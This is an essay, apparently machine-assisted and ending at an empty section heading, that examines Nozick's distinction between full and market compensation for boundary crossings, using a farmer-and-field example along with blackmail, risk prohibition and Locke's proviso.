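# Must compensation for crossing a person's boundary include a share of the gains?

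## What does it mean to compensate someone in full for crossing a boundary?

Compensation is payment that makes up for a loss. When one person takes or uses what belongs to another without consent, the taker sometimes gains more than the owner loses, and a payment that only makes up the loss leaves the rest of the gain with the taker. Suppose a farmer would pay up to $100 for one season's use of a neighbour's field, and the neighbour would accept no less than $40. The farmer plants and harvests the field without asking. Paying the neighbour $40 makes her as well off as she would have been, but leaves the farmer with a gain of $60. The question is who should get that $60. The same question arises if digital minds displace humans and gain far more than the humans lose.

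In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) distinguished a payment that only makes up the loss from one that also reflects the taker's gain. The book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around him in moral space. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that natural rights determine where the line lies. Other philosophers place it on other grounds, but Nozick's questions about crossing it arise either way. Someone crosses a person's boundary by doing something to him or his property that his rights forbid without his consent. A farmer who asks to use another person's field and gets permission does not cross a boundary by using it.

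A society can either forbid boundary crossings or permit them on condition that the crosser compensates the victim. For Nozick, forbidding a crossing means penalising the crosser on top of making him compensate the victim. Even the permissive system has to forbid people from crossing a boundary and then refusing to pay. To keep refusals out of the comparison, Nozick supposes that compensation is easy to collect, and imagines a central computer that moves money from the crosser's account to the victim's.

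*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) independently draws a similar distinction. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what another person is entitled to must buy it at a price the holder agrees to. Under a liability rule, he may take it and pay a value that a court or other public body sets. The same house can have both kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, while the government can take the house by eminent domain, its power to acquire land for public purposes without consent. A liability rule resembles Nozick's permissive system, but it does not specify the amount of compensation. Calabresi and Melamed allow that the official value may be an estimate of what the holder would have sold for, and a court making that estimate for the field might arrive at $40 or at $70.

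Nozick's own measure is more definite. His definition of full compensation compares two situations. In the first, Y has performed an action A and X has received a payment. In the second, Y has not performed A and X has received nothing. The payment compensates X for A if X is no worse off in the first situation than he would have been in the second. With *u* for how well off X is, the condition is:

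*u*(Y does A, X receives the payment) ≥ *u*(Y does not do A, X receives nothing)

Because the definition uses "at least", $40 compensates the neighbour, and so would $70 or $1,000. But a duty to compensate fully requires only the smallest sum that meets the definition, which is what Nozick means by "merely full" compensation. Paying exactly that sum is restoration. For some crossings, such as killing someone, no sum is large enough. As Nozick points out, a rule that allows such acts only with full compensation in effect forbids them.

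It follows that a share of the $60 can be added to full compensation but is never part of it. Nozick's usage differs from ordinary speech, in which full compensation sounds like everything the victim is owed. Someone who thinks the neighbour should get $70 might therefore deny that $40 compensates her fully. In Nozick's sense it does, and the dispute is over whether the farmer owes more than full compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* uses "due compensation" in two senses, first for a payment that leaves the victim no worse off on balance, and later for the payment that divides the gains justly between the two parties. For the field, the first is $40 and the second could be much more.

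### Reservation prices and the contract curve

Nozick also defines full compensation in economists' terms, as a payment that leaves the victim on at least as high an indifference curve as before. An indifference curve is a set of situations that a person ranks as equally good for himself. The neighbour might be indifferent between keeping the field all season with no payment, keeping it for half the season and receiving $15, and losing it all season and receiving $40. Those three situations lie on one curve. Losing the field all season for $50 lies on a higher curve, and losing it for $30 lies on a lower one.

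Her reservation price, the least she would accept, is therefore $40, which keeps her on the curve where she started. The farmer's reservation price, the most he would pay, is $100, which would leave him exactly as well off as if he had never had the field. The $60 difference is the surplus, and any price between the two divides it. At $55, the neighbour gets $15 of the surplus and the farmer gets $45.

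An indifference curve tracks welfare, but a right may not be about welfare. Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, describe a classical liberal view on which a right gives its holder control over a thing, and no point on her indifference curve can replace that control. On that view, the farmer's $40 preserves the value of the neighbour's holdings but not her right. Coleman and Kraus do not adopt this view. They argue that the rule for transferring a thing, whether a property rule or a liability rule, helps determine what the right to it consists in. The liberal objection is serious, but it counts against any payment without consent, whatever its size. If the farmer had paid $90, someone other than the neighbour would still have decided that he would get the field and at what price.

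The two reservation prices do not by themselves determine a bargain. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Francis Edgeworth (1881) proposed the name "contract-curve" for the bargains that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off. He imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, and the two men having to agree on wages and labour. Both men would want to change almost any contract picked at random, but once they reach the contract curve, one of them will always refuse to move. Edgeworth concluded that contract without competition is indeterminate, meaning that self-interest brings the two men to the curve but does not determine where on it they stop.

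*Unit 5 The rules of the game*, from CORE Econ's online economics textbook, gives a numerical example. Angela farms land that belongs to Bruno. Under a new law, he offers her 23 bushels of grain for four and a half hours' work a day, which leaves him 12 bushels. If she worked eight hours instead, the land would yield 46 bushels. She would need at least 30 to be as well off as under the first contract, and he would need at least 12, so her wage can be anywhere from 30 to 34. They settle on 32. Every contract with eight hours of work is efficient, however they divide the grain, so efficiency determines her hours but not her wage.

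The field is a simpler case because only the price is in question. The farmer values the season's use more than the neighbour does, so an efficient bargain gives it to him, and every price from $40 to $100 is on the contract curve. Full compensation is $40, the price in that range most favourable to the farmer, which is why Nozick thought it unfair for a system to require only full compensation.

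He contrasted it with what he called market compensation, the price the two parties would have agreed on if they had negotiated for the victim's consent beforehand. He wrote that this will "usually" be more than full compensation. But if several other neighbours had been offering equally good fields for $40, competition would probably have held the price down to $40, and the two amounts would be the same. Market compensation is also undefined for some crossings. Suppose the farmer's cattle stray into the field and the grazing is worth $25 to him. He would have offered at most $25 and she would have refused anything under $40, so they could not have agreed on a price. He still owes her $40 in full compensation, but there is no surplus to share.

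### Worse off than what?

The figure of $40 depends on a baseline, the situation we compare with the victim's position to decide whether she is worse off. Nozick's definition uses as its baseline a world where the crossing never happened. He says he "shamelessly" ignores the general problems of knowing how well off anyone would have been in that world. He also sets aside some narrower puzzles, though they can change the sum a good deal.

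One question is which baseline to use when the victim's position was already changing. Nozick asks whether it is where the victim was heading or where he was at the time, but gives no answer. Suppose the neighbour's assets are worth $200 when the farmer moves in and $160 at the end of the season, before he has paid her anything. What he owes depends on how she would have fared without him, and on whether the baseline takes that into account.

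| Her assets at season's end, had he stayed away | He owes, if the baseline is where she was | He owes, if the baseline is where she was heading | Left of his $100 on the second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (no change) | $40 | $40 | $60 |
| $230 (improving) | $40 | $70 | $30 |
| $175 (worsening) | $40 | $15 | $85 |
| $150 (worsening faster) | $40 | nothing | $100 |

The definition's words, "than he otherwise would have been", seem to favour where the neighbour was heading as the baseline. This is awkward in the last row, where the farmer took her land without asking and yet owes her nothing. Perhaps she was about to sow a crop that would have failed, and the farmer spared her the expense by occupying the field. In the row where she was improving, she collects $70 without receiving any share of the surplus. A larger payment therefore does not prove that the victim received part of the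 gain, since it may only reflect a higher baseline.

Nozick also asks whether it matters that the victim would have been worse off the next day anyway. Suppose the farmer's tractor wrecks a shed worth $40 to the neighbour, and a storm that night would have flattened it. She is $40 worse off that evening, but by the following evening she is hardly worse off than she would have been. In a footnote, he raises the question of when the victim has to be indifferent between the two situations. She might need $40 on the day of an injury but only $25 a year later. Nozick remarks that measuring at the time of payment would encourage crossings, "since time heals wounds", and here the crosser would save $15 by waiting a year.

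The only puzzle he thought he had to discuss is whether the victim must limit her own loss. Suppose the neighbour used to graze cattle on the field. If she does nothing when the farmer plants it, she loses $70. If she rents pasture elsewhere, she loses $40. If the farmer must pay whatever she actually loses, she has no financial reason to move the cattle, because her loss is covered either way. But the farmer could offer her $50 to move them, $10 more than she would lose by doing so. He would then pay $50 instead of $70, and she would be $10 better off.

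Nozick tentatively prefers a different rule, under which the crosser pays for how much worse off his action "would have made a reasonably prudently acting X". The farmer owes $40 whatever the neighbour does, and if she does nothing she bears the other $30 herself. Under the basic definition, we need to know only how the victim ranks two situations to tell whether she is no worse off. Nozick's rule raises an idle victim's welfare by the amount a prudent one would have lost, so we also need to measure the gap between two levels of welfare and add it to a third. He therefore notes that his rule requires measuring utility on an interval scale, where differences have a size, as they do between temperatures in Celsius.

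His rule assumes reasonable precautions as well as a reasonable response, and precautions cost money. Suppose the neighbour paid $10 the year before for the option of using spare pasture, as a prudent owner would have, and the option cuts her loss from $40 to $20. The farmer now owes her $20. She does not recover the $10, because she would have spent it whether or not he came. If restoration is all he owes, he keeps $80 of his $100 instead of $60 because she took the precaution.

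## Why did Nozick think it unfair to pay only what restores the victim?

If the farmer pays only enough to make up the neighbour's loss, the farmer keeps the whole surplus, however large. Nozick objects to this in a short passage titled "Dividing the Benefits of Exchange", where he asks why a society should not permit every boundary crossing as long as the crosser pays full compensation. He also has a longer argument from fear, that people would dread some crossings even if they knew they would be fully compensated. The two arguments are independent, and he notes that the one about dividing the benefits would remain even if the one from fear failed.

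In the steps below, $m is the reservation price of someone selling permission to cross, and $n is the buyer's.

1. A crosser who pays full compensation and nothing more pays $m.
2. If anyone may cross for $m, no buyer needs to offer more beforehand. Permitting every crossing at full compensation is therefore equivalent to requiring every prior agreement to be at the point on the contract curve that the buyer likes best.
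3. When $n is more than $m, no acceptable theory of a just price tells us which price between them to choose.
4. Nobody has produced a reason why all exchanges should take place at the price one party most favours.
5. The system therefore divides the benefits of exchange "in an unfair and arbitrary manner".

To see why step 2 holds, suppose the neighbour asks the farmer for $70. If he needs her consent, he can't have the field unless she agrees, so he may well pay. Under the permissive system he can take the field and pay $40 afterwards, so he loses nothing if she refuses, and anything he pays above $40 is a gift. The equivalence covers only what each of them ends up with. It leaves out her consent, which the farmer has if she sells for $40 but not if he takes the field and pays her $40.

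For step 3, Nozick notes that game theorists had proposed various formulas for dividing a surplus, which he takes as a sign that the question of a fair price was still open.

### What the argument rules out

The argument counts equally against requiring every crosser to hand over his whole gain. Under that rule, the farmer would pay $100 and the neighbour would get all of the surplus. Step 4 gives us no more reason to accept this as a general rule than to accept restoration.

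Nozick does think that a wrongdoer should lose his gains, but for a different reason. On the retributive theory of punishment he describes, a person who has compensated his victims must also give up any ill-gotten gain he has left, though not necessarily to them. In a footnote about fines, he supposes that a protective association, a firm that people without a state would pay to protect their rights, would use such money to lower its prices. Taking the $60 from the farmer therefore doesn't require giving any of it to the neighbour. The argument about dividing benefits does support giving her some of it, because it treats the two as parties to an exchange.

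The argument does not tell us how much more than full compensation the farmer should pay. A general rule of full compensation plus one dollar would set the price at $41, which is not the price the farmer most favours, so step 4 does not exclude it. But anyone who finds $40 unfair will find $41 almost as unfair. To reject $41 we need some idea of a fair price, and according to step 3 we have none. The argument also cannot show that $40 is unfair in itself. If the neighbour happily rents out her field for $40, Nozick has no complaint. He objects to a system that sets the price at the bottom of the range for everyone.

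Nozick calls the system both unfair and arbitrary without distinguishing the two. A rule that chose between $40 and $100 by coin toss would be arbitrary, but it would give both sides the same chance. Paying only what restores the victim favours the crosser every time, which is a better reason than arbitrariness for calling it unfair.

A defender of restoration might reply that people take turns, since the neighbour will sometimes cross other people's boundaries and keep the surplus herself. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, discusses a similar proposal about risk, which Nozick took from Charles Fried. Under that proposal, each of us might let others impose trivial risks on us in return for being allowed to do the same to them. Sobel cites Peter Railton's objection that people impose quite unequal risks on one another. The objection applies to surpluses too.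 Someone who owns many things that others want, and wants few of theirs, would repeatedly lose the surplus, and someone too poor to pay full compensation would never get a turn at crossing.

### Middlemen and market prices

Under the permissive system, anyone can own a thing by seizing it and compensating its owner. He then keeps it until someone else takes it and compensates him. Suppose the neighbour has a cart that she would sell for $40. A trader would pay up to $70 for it, and the farmer would pay up to $100. The trader takes the cart first and pays her $40. The farmer then takes it from the trader and pays him $70. The trader and the farmer have each gained $30, and the neighbour has gained nothing.

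Nozick asks why "this sort of middleman" should receive anything. An ordinary middleman buys from the owner at a price she accepts, and may find a buyer she would not have found. The trader did neither, and the farmer could have gone straight to the neighbour. The trader got half of the surplus on the cart merely by reaching the neighbour before the farmer did, which counts against defending restoration on the ground that the surplus should go to whoever finds a better use for a thing.

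A different problem arises when several people want the same thing. Suppose two other farmers would each pay $70 to use the field for the season, and the neighbour knows it. She would have accepted $40 from a lone buyer, but now she may value the field's use at $70, because she could get that much for it. A payment of $40 would then leave her worse off. Full compensation would be $70, which is also the market price, so there would be no clear line between full and market compensation.

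But the other farmers might not pay $70 under the permissive system, since they could also take the field first and compensate her later. Nozick asks whether markets would even exist under that system. To work out what restores the neighbour, we would have to separate her own preferences from her knowledge of what other people want and would pay. He thinks that some complicated set of counterfactuals might do this, but that nobody has supplied one.

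In a footnote, he finds a similar problem in economists' usual explanation of exchange, that each person prefers what the other has. Suppose a baseball team likes Adams better than Baker but trades Adams for Baker so that it can trade Baker to another team for Clark, whom it likes best. One could say that the team really prefers Baker to Adams, because it can trade Baker for Clark. On that principle, people rank a thing at least as high as anything they know they can exchange it for. But then, in an ordinary swap, each person ranks his own thing at least as high as the other person's, so neither prefers what the other has, and the usual explanation fails.

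The neighbour's reservation price has the same weakness. If it depends on what she expects buyers to pay, we cannot find it first and then use it to calculate the surplus. This dependence may help her when several buyers compete and the law stops them from simply taking the field, because full compensation then rises towards the market price. If the farmer is the only buyer, however, she has no other offers to point to, and the whole $60 remains to be divided.

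### Using a thing and damaging it

Someone might try to limit the argument to cases where the crosser uses the victim's property as a resource. The farmer who plants the field uses it to produce a crop, which is something like an exchange with the neighbour, so he should pay a market price. If he only damages her land as a side effect of working his own, full compensation would be enough.

Nozick considers this distinction in another footnote and rejects it, because places to dump side effects are resources with a price. Suppose dirty water from the farmer's dairy runs into the neighbour's ditch. She would accept $40 to let it in, and piping it elsewhere would cost him $100. Using her ditch and paying her $40 therefore saves him $60, the same amount he gained from her field. Calling the dirty water a side effect does not give him a better claim to the $60.

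The reply works only when the crosser gains from the crossing, for example by saving money by letting the damage happen. It does not cover every accident. If a spark from a well-kept tractor burns down the neighbour's shed, the farmer owes her for the shed but gains nothing from the fire, so there is no surplus to share.

### Finding the price without a negotiation

Nozick denies that market compensation would save the permissive system from the charge of unfairness, even though it would give the neighbour whatever share of the gains she could have bargained for. He argues that the best way to discover what price a negotiation would have reached is to let the negotiation take place, and that any other method would be "highly inaccurate, as well as incredibly cumbersome".

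These practical objections do not show that the price would be unfair if a court could find it. But the problem may be more fundamental than he says, because a bargain without competition is indeterminate, as Edgeworth argued. The farmer and the neighbour might have agreed on $55 if she was impatient and on $85 if he was. A court asking what they would have agreed on may find several equally good answers.

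Full compensation is also hard to measure. Only the neighbour knows her reservation price, and once the farmer has taken the field she has a reason to exaggerate it. Sobel notes that people might misrepresent their preferences, and that this causes trouble wherever a system relies on compensation, including where Nozick permits it. Nozick's definition also makes a more basic assumption, that there are facts about how much worse off someone is and some way to find them out. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, reports that many anarchists influenced by the Austrian school of economics are sceptical about this. If they are right, a court could not determine the $40 figure any more reliably than the $70 one.

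So the difficulty of finding the price is a good reason to make people negotiate when they can, but it does little to justify paying only $40 once the crossing has happened. An estimate of the negotiated price could be too high or too low, whereas $40 is certainly too low if the neighbour would have won any part of the surplus by bargaining.

A few pages later, Nozick returns to market compensation with the example of someone who announces that he may do something frightening to people and promises to compensate everyone the announcement scares. Nozick suggests that one might require this person to pay market compensation, in line with his argument about fair prices. He treats this as the fairer standard, though he adds that the amount would be almost impossible to determine without actual negotiations, because fear looks very different in hindsight.

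### A single justified crossing

The argument is against a general permission to cross boundaries. Step 2 assumes that anyone may cross a boundary if they pay full compensation, so owners can no longer hold out for more. A single justified crossing does not change anyone else's bargains.

Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, gives the example of taking someone's gun without permission to protect ten innocent people from a murderer. He says this infringes the owner's right but may not violate it. A person infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without suitable authorisation, and violates it only if he also has no conclusive justification. Someone who infringes a right typically has some duty as a result, such as a duty to apologise or compensate. According to Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, many rights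 theorists hold that someone who causes a loss by infringing another person's claim must compensate at least part of that loss. This duty depends on the owner's loss, so it does not by itself entitle the owner to a share of anyone's gain.

Step 4 can still apply to a single case. Suppose nobody can reach the neighbour before the planting season ends, and the farmer is justified in using her field without asking. He gains $100 and pays her $40. The fact that he crossed only once does not explain why he should have the whole surplus.

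The gun case is different because the person who takes the gun may gain nothing for himself, and the benefit goes to ten people who would otherwise have died. If the owner had bargained at that moment, he might have demanded everything they had. A payment based on that price would reward him for an opportunity to exploit them. So for a single crossing, the argument supports a presumption that the victim should get a share of the gains, though there may be particular reasons against it.

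### Is the real fault the price or the missing consent?

A society that accepts the argument could forbid crossings, so that buyers have to negotiate, or keep permitting them and make the crosser pay more. Nozick presents the argument as a reason to forbid crossings, but Sobel thinks it supports only the higher payment. Sobel calls the view that people may cross a boundary without consent if they pay enough "cross and compensate", and he reads Nozick as committed to a limited version of it. He compares paying only what restores the victim to making everyone who sells milk truthfully announce the lowest price they would accept. He finds the complaint of unfairness reasonable but "easily cured", because the crosser can pay somewhat more under some fair method of dividing the benefits.

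"Easily" is optimistic, because Nozick knew of no acceptable theory of a fair price. But a rough division would be enough to answer the complaint that one side gets all the gain. If the only problem with paying the neighbour $40 is that she gets no share of the gain, paying her $70 solves the problem.

Nozick does not think a share of the gains is always enough. He concludes that when a crossing has only marginal benefits, efficiency is not a sufficient reason to leave it unpenalised, even if the crosser pays more than full compensation and so does not keep all the gains. He refers back to further objections to a permissive system, which sharing the gains does not remove: it uses persons as means, it lets others arbitrarily thwart their plans, some injuries are beyond compensation, and a crosser may be unable to pay what he turns out to owe.

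This passage supports a rival reading, that the main fault in the permissive system is the victim's lack of consent, which no payment can make up for. This reading fits Nozick's view that the core of owning something is the right to decide what happens to it. It also fits his account of moral constraints, which forbid using a person for other ends without that person's consent. On this reading, the unfair price is a further objection to a system he had other grounds to reject.

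Sobel agrees that the tension with consent is real, but he treats it as a problem for Nozick, not as Nozick's reason for rejecting cross and compensate. He also doubts the objection about using persons as means. If being used makes the neighbour worse off, the farmer can compensate her for that too. Nozick's strongest warnings about using people as means concern sacrificing one person for others, and someone who ends up no worse off by her own standards has arguably not sacrificed anything. On the rival reading, how well off she ends up is irrelevant, because using someone without her consent is already using her as a means.

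Vallentyne's distinction between two kinds of right helps to explain the disagreement. A choice-protecting right forbids others to do something without the holder's valid consent, while a simple interest-protecting right forbids it only when it is against the holder's interests. He says Nozick assumes rights of the first kind and never considers the second. If the neighbour's right protects her choices, the farmer breaches it however much he pays. If it protects only her interests, $40 may be enough to prevent a breach, since she ends up no worse off. Neither kind of right by itself entitles her to a share of the gains, so the case for a share needs another premise, such as Nozick's claim about fairness.

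Some of Sobel's own objections to cross and compensate also concern consent. If other people may decide what happens to our bodies as long as they pay, they seem to be part owners of us. Nozick makes the same complaint against theories of justice that redistribute wealth. Sobel also considers an owner who expressly forbids a crossing, whatever the price, but later finds that some sum would leave her unharmed. Either her refusal counts for nothing or cross and compensate must have limits.

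Market compensation is also hard to apply to an owner who would have refused every offer. Suppose the neighbour would never have rented out the field because her father had cleared it, but after the harvest she admits that $40 leaves her no worse off. No negotiation would have produced a price, so a court cannot base compensation on one. If it falls back on full compensation, she gets only $40 despite her firm objection, while a neighbour who would gladly have rented out the field for $70 gets $70.

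As Warren observes, libertarians do not generally accept that merely hypothetical consent justifies what would otherwise violate a right, and such consent tends to matter where explicit consent is impossible. The neighbour was able to answer, and she refused. Imagining that she agreed therefore cannot show that the farmer was entitled to the field, though an imagined bargain might still help a court decide what he should pay her.

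The rival reading therefore gives a reason to forbid the taking, but it does not make $40 an adequate payment once the farmer has taken the field. It would be odd if he owed less because no sum could have entitled him to use it. He still has a surplus of $60, and we can still ask, as Nozick does, why he should keep all of it.

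## When did Nozick himself allow payment without a share?

Nozick discusses three situations in which one side may keep all the gains, even though the other side gives something up. In the first, someone offers to drop a plan for money, but he made the plan only to be paid for dropping it. In the second, people forbid a person to do something because it might harm them. In the third, someone takes a thing that nobody owns. In each, we can ask whether Nozick contradicts his complaint that $40 is an unfair price for the field.

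### Selling a promise not to act

Nozick calls an exchange productive, roughly, if it leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. Buying a loaf from a baker is productive because the buyer is better off than if the baker had never existed. Paying a thug not to beat him up is unproductive, because without the thug the buyer would be just as safe and would still have his money.

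This is only a rough test, as Nozick shows with the example of a neighbour who plans an ugly building on his own land, which he has a right to do. Suppose the building is worth $40 to him, and the woman next door would pay up to $100 to keep her view. She would be better off if he did not exist, since nobody else would build such a thing. Yet Nozick says that paying him to drop his plan is a productive exchange. The price can be anything from $40 to $100, and Nozick's argument about dividing the benefits applies to it.

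Now suppose the man has no wish for a tower, and draws up the plan only so that she will pay him to abandon it. Nozick counts this exchange as unproductive. For him, an exchange is unproductive when two conditions hold:

1. The buyer is no better off than if the seller did not exist or had nothing to do with her.
2. The seller planned the activity only in order to sell his promise not to do it.

When both conditions hold, Nozick thinks it fair that the buyer "merely barely compensates" the seller, if she owes him anything. The man with the sham plan gives up nothing by dropping it, so the buyer owes him nothing.

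Nozick supports this by asking what would happen if everyone knew that such payments were impossible. The man with the sham plan would have no reason to build, so the woman would keep her view without paying. A ban on selling bread, in contrast, would leave the baker's customers worse off. Nozick finds it strange to call an exchange productive if one party would lose nothing from a ban on it.

Nozick treats blackmail the same way. Suppose a blackmailer's victim would pay $1,000 to keep a secret quiet. Nozick allows the blackmailer to charge only for what he gives up by staying silent. If nobody else wants the secret, he may charge nothing. If a newspaper would pay $300 for it, he may charge the victim $300. The victim's $1,000 does not count as something he gives up, because if it did, any price the victim was willing to pay would be justified.

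Nozick also discusses an author whose research turns up a fact that someone wants kept private. Suppose the author expects $5,000 in royalties if the book includes the fact and $4,200 if it does not. He may charge at most $800 for leaving it out, even if the other person would pay $3,000. In a footnote, Nozick adds that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently. If the pleasure of revealing the fact is worth $200 to this author, he could presumably charge $1,000. A racketeer who enjoys violence may not charge for giving up that pleasure, because he has no right to commit the violence.

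| Seller | What he gives up | The most the buyer would pay | What Nozick lets him charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who wants the tower | $40 | $100 | Anything from $40 to $100 |
| Man with a sham plan | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Blackmailer with no other buyer | nothing | $1,000 | nothing |
| Blackmailer with a newspaper's offer | $300 | $1,000 | $300 |
| Author | $800 | $3,000 | $800 |

The author does not fit the two conditions. He wants to include the fact because it would sell books, not because someone might pay him to leave it out. He is like the man who wants the tower in this respect, and that man may bargain for a share of the surplus. Nozick does not explain why the author may not. Under the two conditions, it seems the author should be free to ask for up to $3,000, so Nozick appears to have misapplied his own rule.

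The American economist Murray Rothbard, who defended a free market without any state, attacked the idea of unproductive exchange. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter republished by Mises Daily, he calls it the "drop dead" principle, because it depends on whether one party would be better off if the other dropped dead. He points out that two bidders for the same painting would each be better off if the other died, as would two men courting the same woman. But a bidder wants the painting for himself and is not selling his rival a promise to stop bidding. Rothbard also leaves out the condition about motive when he describes the ugly building. He takes Nozick to outlaw the sale when the builder proposes it and allow it when the neighbour does, and asks why it should matter who makes the offer. Nozick's distinction depends instead on why the builder made the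 plan.

Rothbard has a stronger objection when he says that no outsider could find out how much a blackmailer would enjoy telling a secret. Likewise, the man with the sham plan could start digging foundations and insist he had always wanted a tower. Rothbard also cites the economist Walter Block, who argued that a ban on blackmail can hurt the victim, because a blackmailer who can't charge for his silence may tell everyone the secret. This is a good objection to the claim that the victim would lose nothing from a ban, but only when the blackmailer would tell the secret out of spite or for fun. Someone who uncovered it solely to sell his silence has no reason to reveal it once he can't be paid.

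### Forbidding people to take risks

An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive, they are safer, but he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick thinks that people who gain security in this way must compensate the person they restrict. Full compensation would cover his whole loss, but under Nozick's principle of compensation they owe him only for the disadvantages they impose. Someone is disadvantaged in this sense when he is worse off than people normally are.

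Suppose a driving ban costs a man $3,000 a year: $2,000 for taxis to work and the shops, and $1,000 in lost prize money from amateur racing. Most people can drive to work and the shops, so having to take taxis disadvantages him. Few people earn anything from racing, so losing the prize money makes him worse off without disadvantaging him. Under the principle, he is owed $2,000. If other road users would have paid $10,000 for the extra safety, the ban's benefit exceeds his loss by $7,000. He gets none of that surplus and is still $1,000 short of full compensation.

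Nozick thinks we owe no compensation to a person we stop from playing Russian roulette on us, or to a manufacturer we stop from using a dangerous process if he has other profitable ways to make his product. If the dangerous process were the manufacturer's only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks we should perhaps compensate him, because most people have one.

We know who the epileptic drivers are, so Nozick has to explain why other people need not negotiate with them to buy their agreement not to drive. He answers that when one person's activity endangers another, it is appropriate to always set the price at one end of the contract curve, so that the driver need receive no more than full compensation. The extra payment the driver could have bargained for is not part of his loss. A few pages later, Nozick says that compensation in such cases need not even return a person to his earlier position.

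Nozick acknowledges that this is not the usual compensation for crossing a boundary. One could move the boundary so that people cross it only when they disadvantage someone, but he thinks this would disguise a real difference. He considers the objection that either we have a right to forbid the driving and owe nothing, or we have no such right and should not forbid it. He replies that we may have a right to forbid it only on condition that we compensate the driver. He admits that he is not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he has not worked out.

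Nozick needed the principle to defend the minimal state. He imagines a protective association that grows powerful enough to stop outsiders from using unreliable methods to enforce their rights against its clients. It compensates the outsiders by protecting them too, at a reduced price if necessary. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield considers an outsider who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged her. The association offers her protection but doesn't replace the thrill. She is worse off, but by Nozick's standard she is not disadvantaged. Handfield concludes that disadvantage is an objective measure, whereas full compensation depends on the victim's own preferences.

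Handfield divides the people whom we might forbid to do something into three groups. If we are better off because we can trade with them, we owe them market compensation. If we are not, but they have their own reasons for the activity, we owe them only for the disadvantages of being forbidden. If they merely want us to pay them to stop, we owe them nothing. This works for risky activities but would be too harsh as a general rule. The man who really wants the tower would get no share, because he has his own reasons for building it and the woman next door would be better off without him. But Nozick limits the lower payment to cases where the buyer gains only a smaller chance that someone will cross her boundary. A tower on the man's own land spoils her view without crossing her boundary, so the limit excludes this case.

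### Taking what nobody owns

Locke held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call Locke's proviso. Nozick distinguishes a strict version from a weaker one. On the strict version, a person who takes a plot of land must not reduce other people's chances to improve their own situations by taking land, unless something makes up for the loss. On the weaker version, the person must not leave others worse off by ending their free use of what he takes.

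The strict version seems to rule out private land altogether once land runs short. If there are ten plots and eleven people, whoever takes the tenth plot leaves the eleventh person with nothing to take, so he may not take it. But then whoever took the ninth plot left the next person with nothing he was allowed to take, so that wasn't allowed either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first plot. Nozick avoids this by adopting something like the weaker version, since people who can't acquire land may still have land to use.

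The weaker version of the proviso requires the taker to make up others' losses but not to share the gains. Suppose two herders each make $40 a season by grazing animals on an open pasture. One of them fences it, improves it, and hires the other for $40 a season. The pasture now yields $200. The hired herder is no worse off than before, so the proviso is satisfied, and the herder who built the fence keeps $160, which includes the entire $120 gain. If he hired nobody, he could instead compensate the other herder for the lost grazing, since Nozick allows a taking that would otherwise violate the proviso if the taker makes up the loss.

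The other herder might not even receive a direct payment. Nozick counts the general benefits of private property, such as productive use of land and a choice of employers for unpopular people, towards making up for lost freedom to use things. If these benefits are worth $40 to the other herder, the one who built the fence may owe him nothing more. Nozick leaves open which baseline to use, but he thinks it is very low compared with what people produce under private property. He therefore thinks only a catastrophe or something like it would violate the proviso.

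When someone's ownership leaves others worse off, Nozick's proviso can reduce what the owner may charge. Nozick says that someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if there were others when he acquired it that have since dried up. He would have a stronger claim to set his own price if his hole had survived because of precautions he took. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals can sell it on his own terms, because his use of the chemicals deprives no one of anything. So a thirsty traveller may be able to get water without paying the share of the gains that the owner would have won by bargaining, but a sick person can't get the drug on those terms.

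### The claim of someone who merely holds land

The idea of productive exchange seems to threaten the neighbour's claim to part of the $60 from her field. She did not make the land, so if she had never existed, the farmer might have found it unowned and used it for free. He would then be better off without her, just as the woman with the view would be better off without the man next door.

But Nozick counts an exchange as unproductive only if the seller's sole motive is to be paid. The neighbour has her own use for the field, which is why she would refuse less than $40. She is like the man who really wants the tower, and the farmer is not paying her to stop endangering him. She therefore keeps her claim to a share, as would humans who were using land that digital minds wanted.

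We also can't be sure that the farmer would have had the field for nothing, because someone else might have owned it and asked for more. Nozick notices the same complication with blackmail, where another blackmailer might have found the secret and charged a higher price. He doesn't think it worth the effort to state his test precisely enough to exclude such cases. They may be rare in blackmail, but they are likely to be more common with land, since good land seldom stays unowned for long.

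Rabinowitz, in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues that Nozick is committed to a right to refuse productive exchanges. In one of his examples, John needs a rope from Sam's boat to save his drowning daughter, and Sam refuses. Rabinowitz thinks a rule of mutual aid, which would let John take the rope and pay for it, is better. But he reads Nozick as siding with Sam, partly because the refusal leaves John no worse off than if Sam had never existed, since there would then have been no rope. This reasoning suits things that people make or bring with them, but the field would exist without the neighbour. Her refusal might therefore leave the farmer worse off than if the neighbour had never existed, so her right to refuse has to rest on how she came to own the field.

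A man who has no use for an unowned field, and fences it solely to charge the next person who wants it, looks much like a blackmailer. An investor who bought the field to resell it has a better claim. If another farmer would pay him $70, he can charge $70 even under the rule for blackmail, because he gives up that sale. Nozick also says that private property is beneficial partly because some owners hold resources back for future buyers.

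If the farmer is the only possible buyer, however, the rule for blackmail would require the investor to give up the field for nothing, even if he had paid its last owner $40. Nozick would surely not accept that. His examples of unproductive exchange all involve people who sell a promise not to do something, and he probably did not mean the idea to cover sales of property.

### The charge of inconsistency

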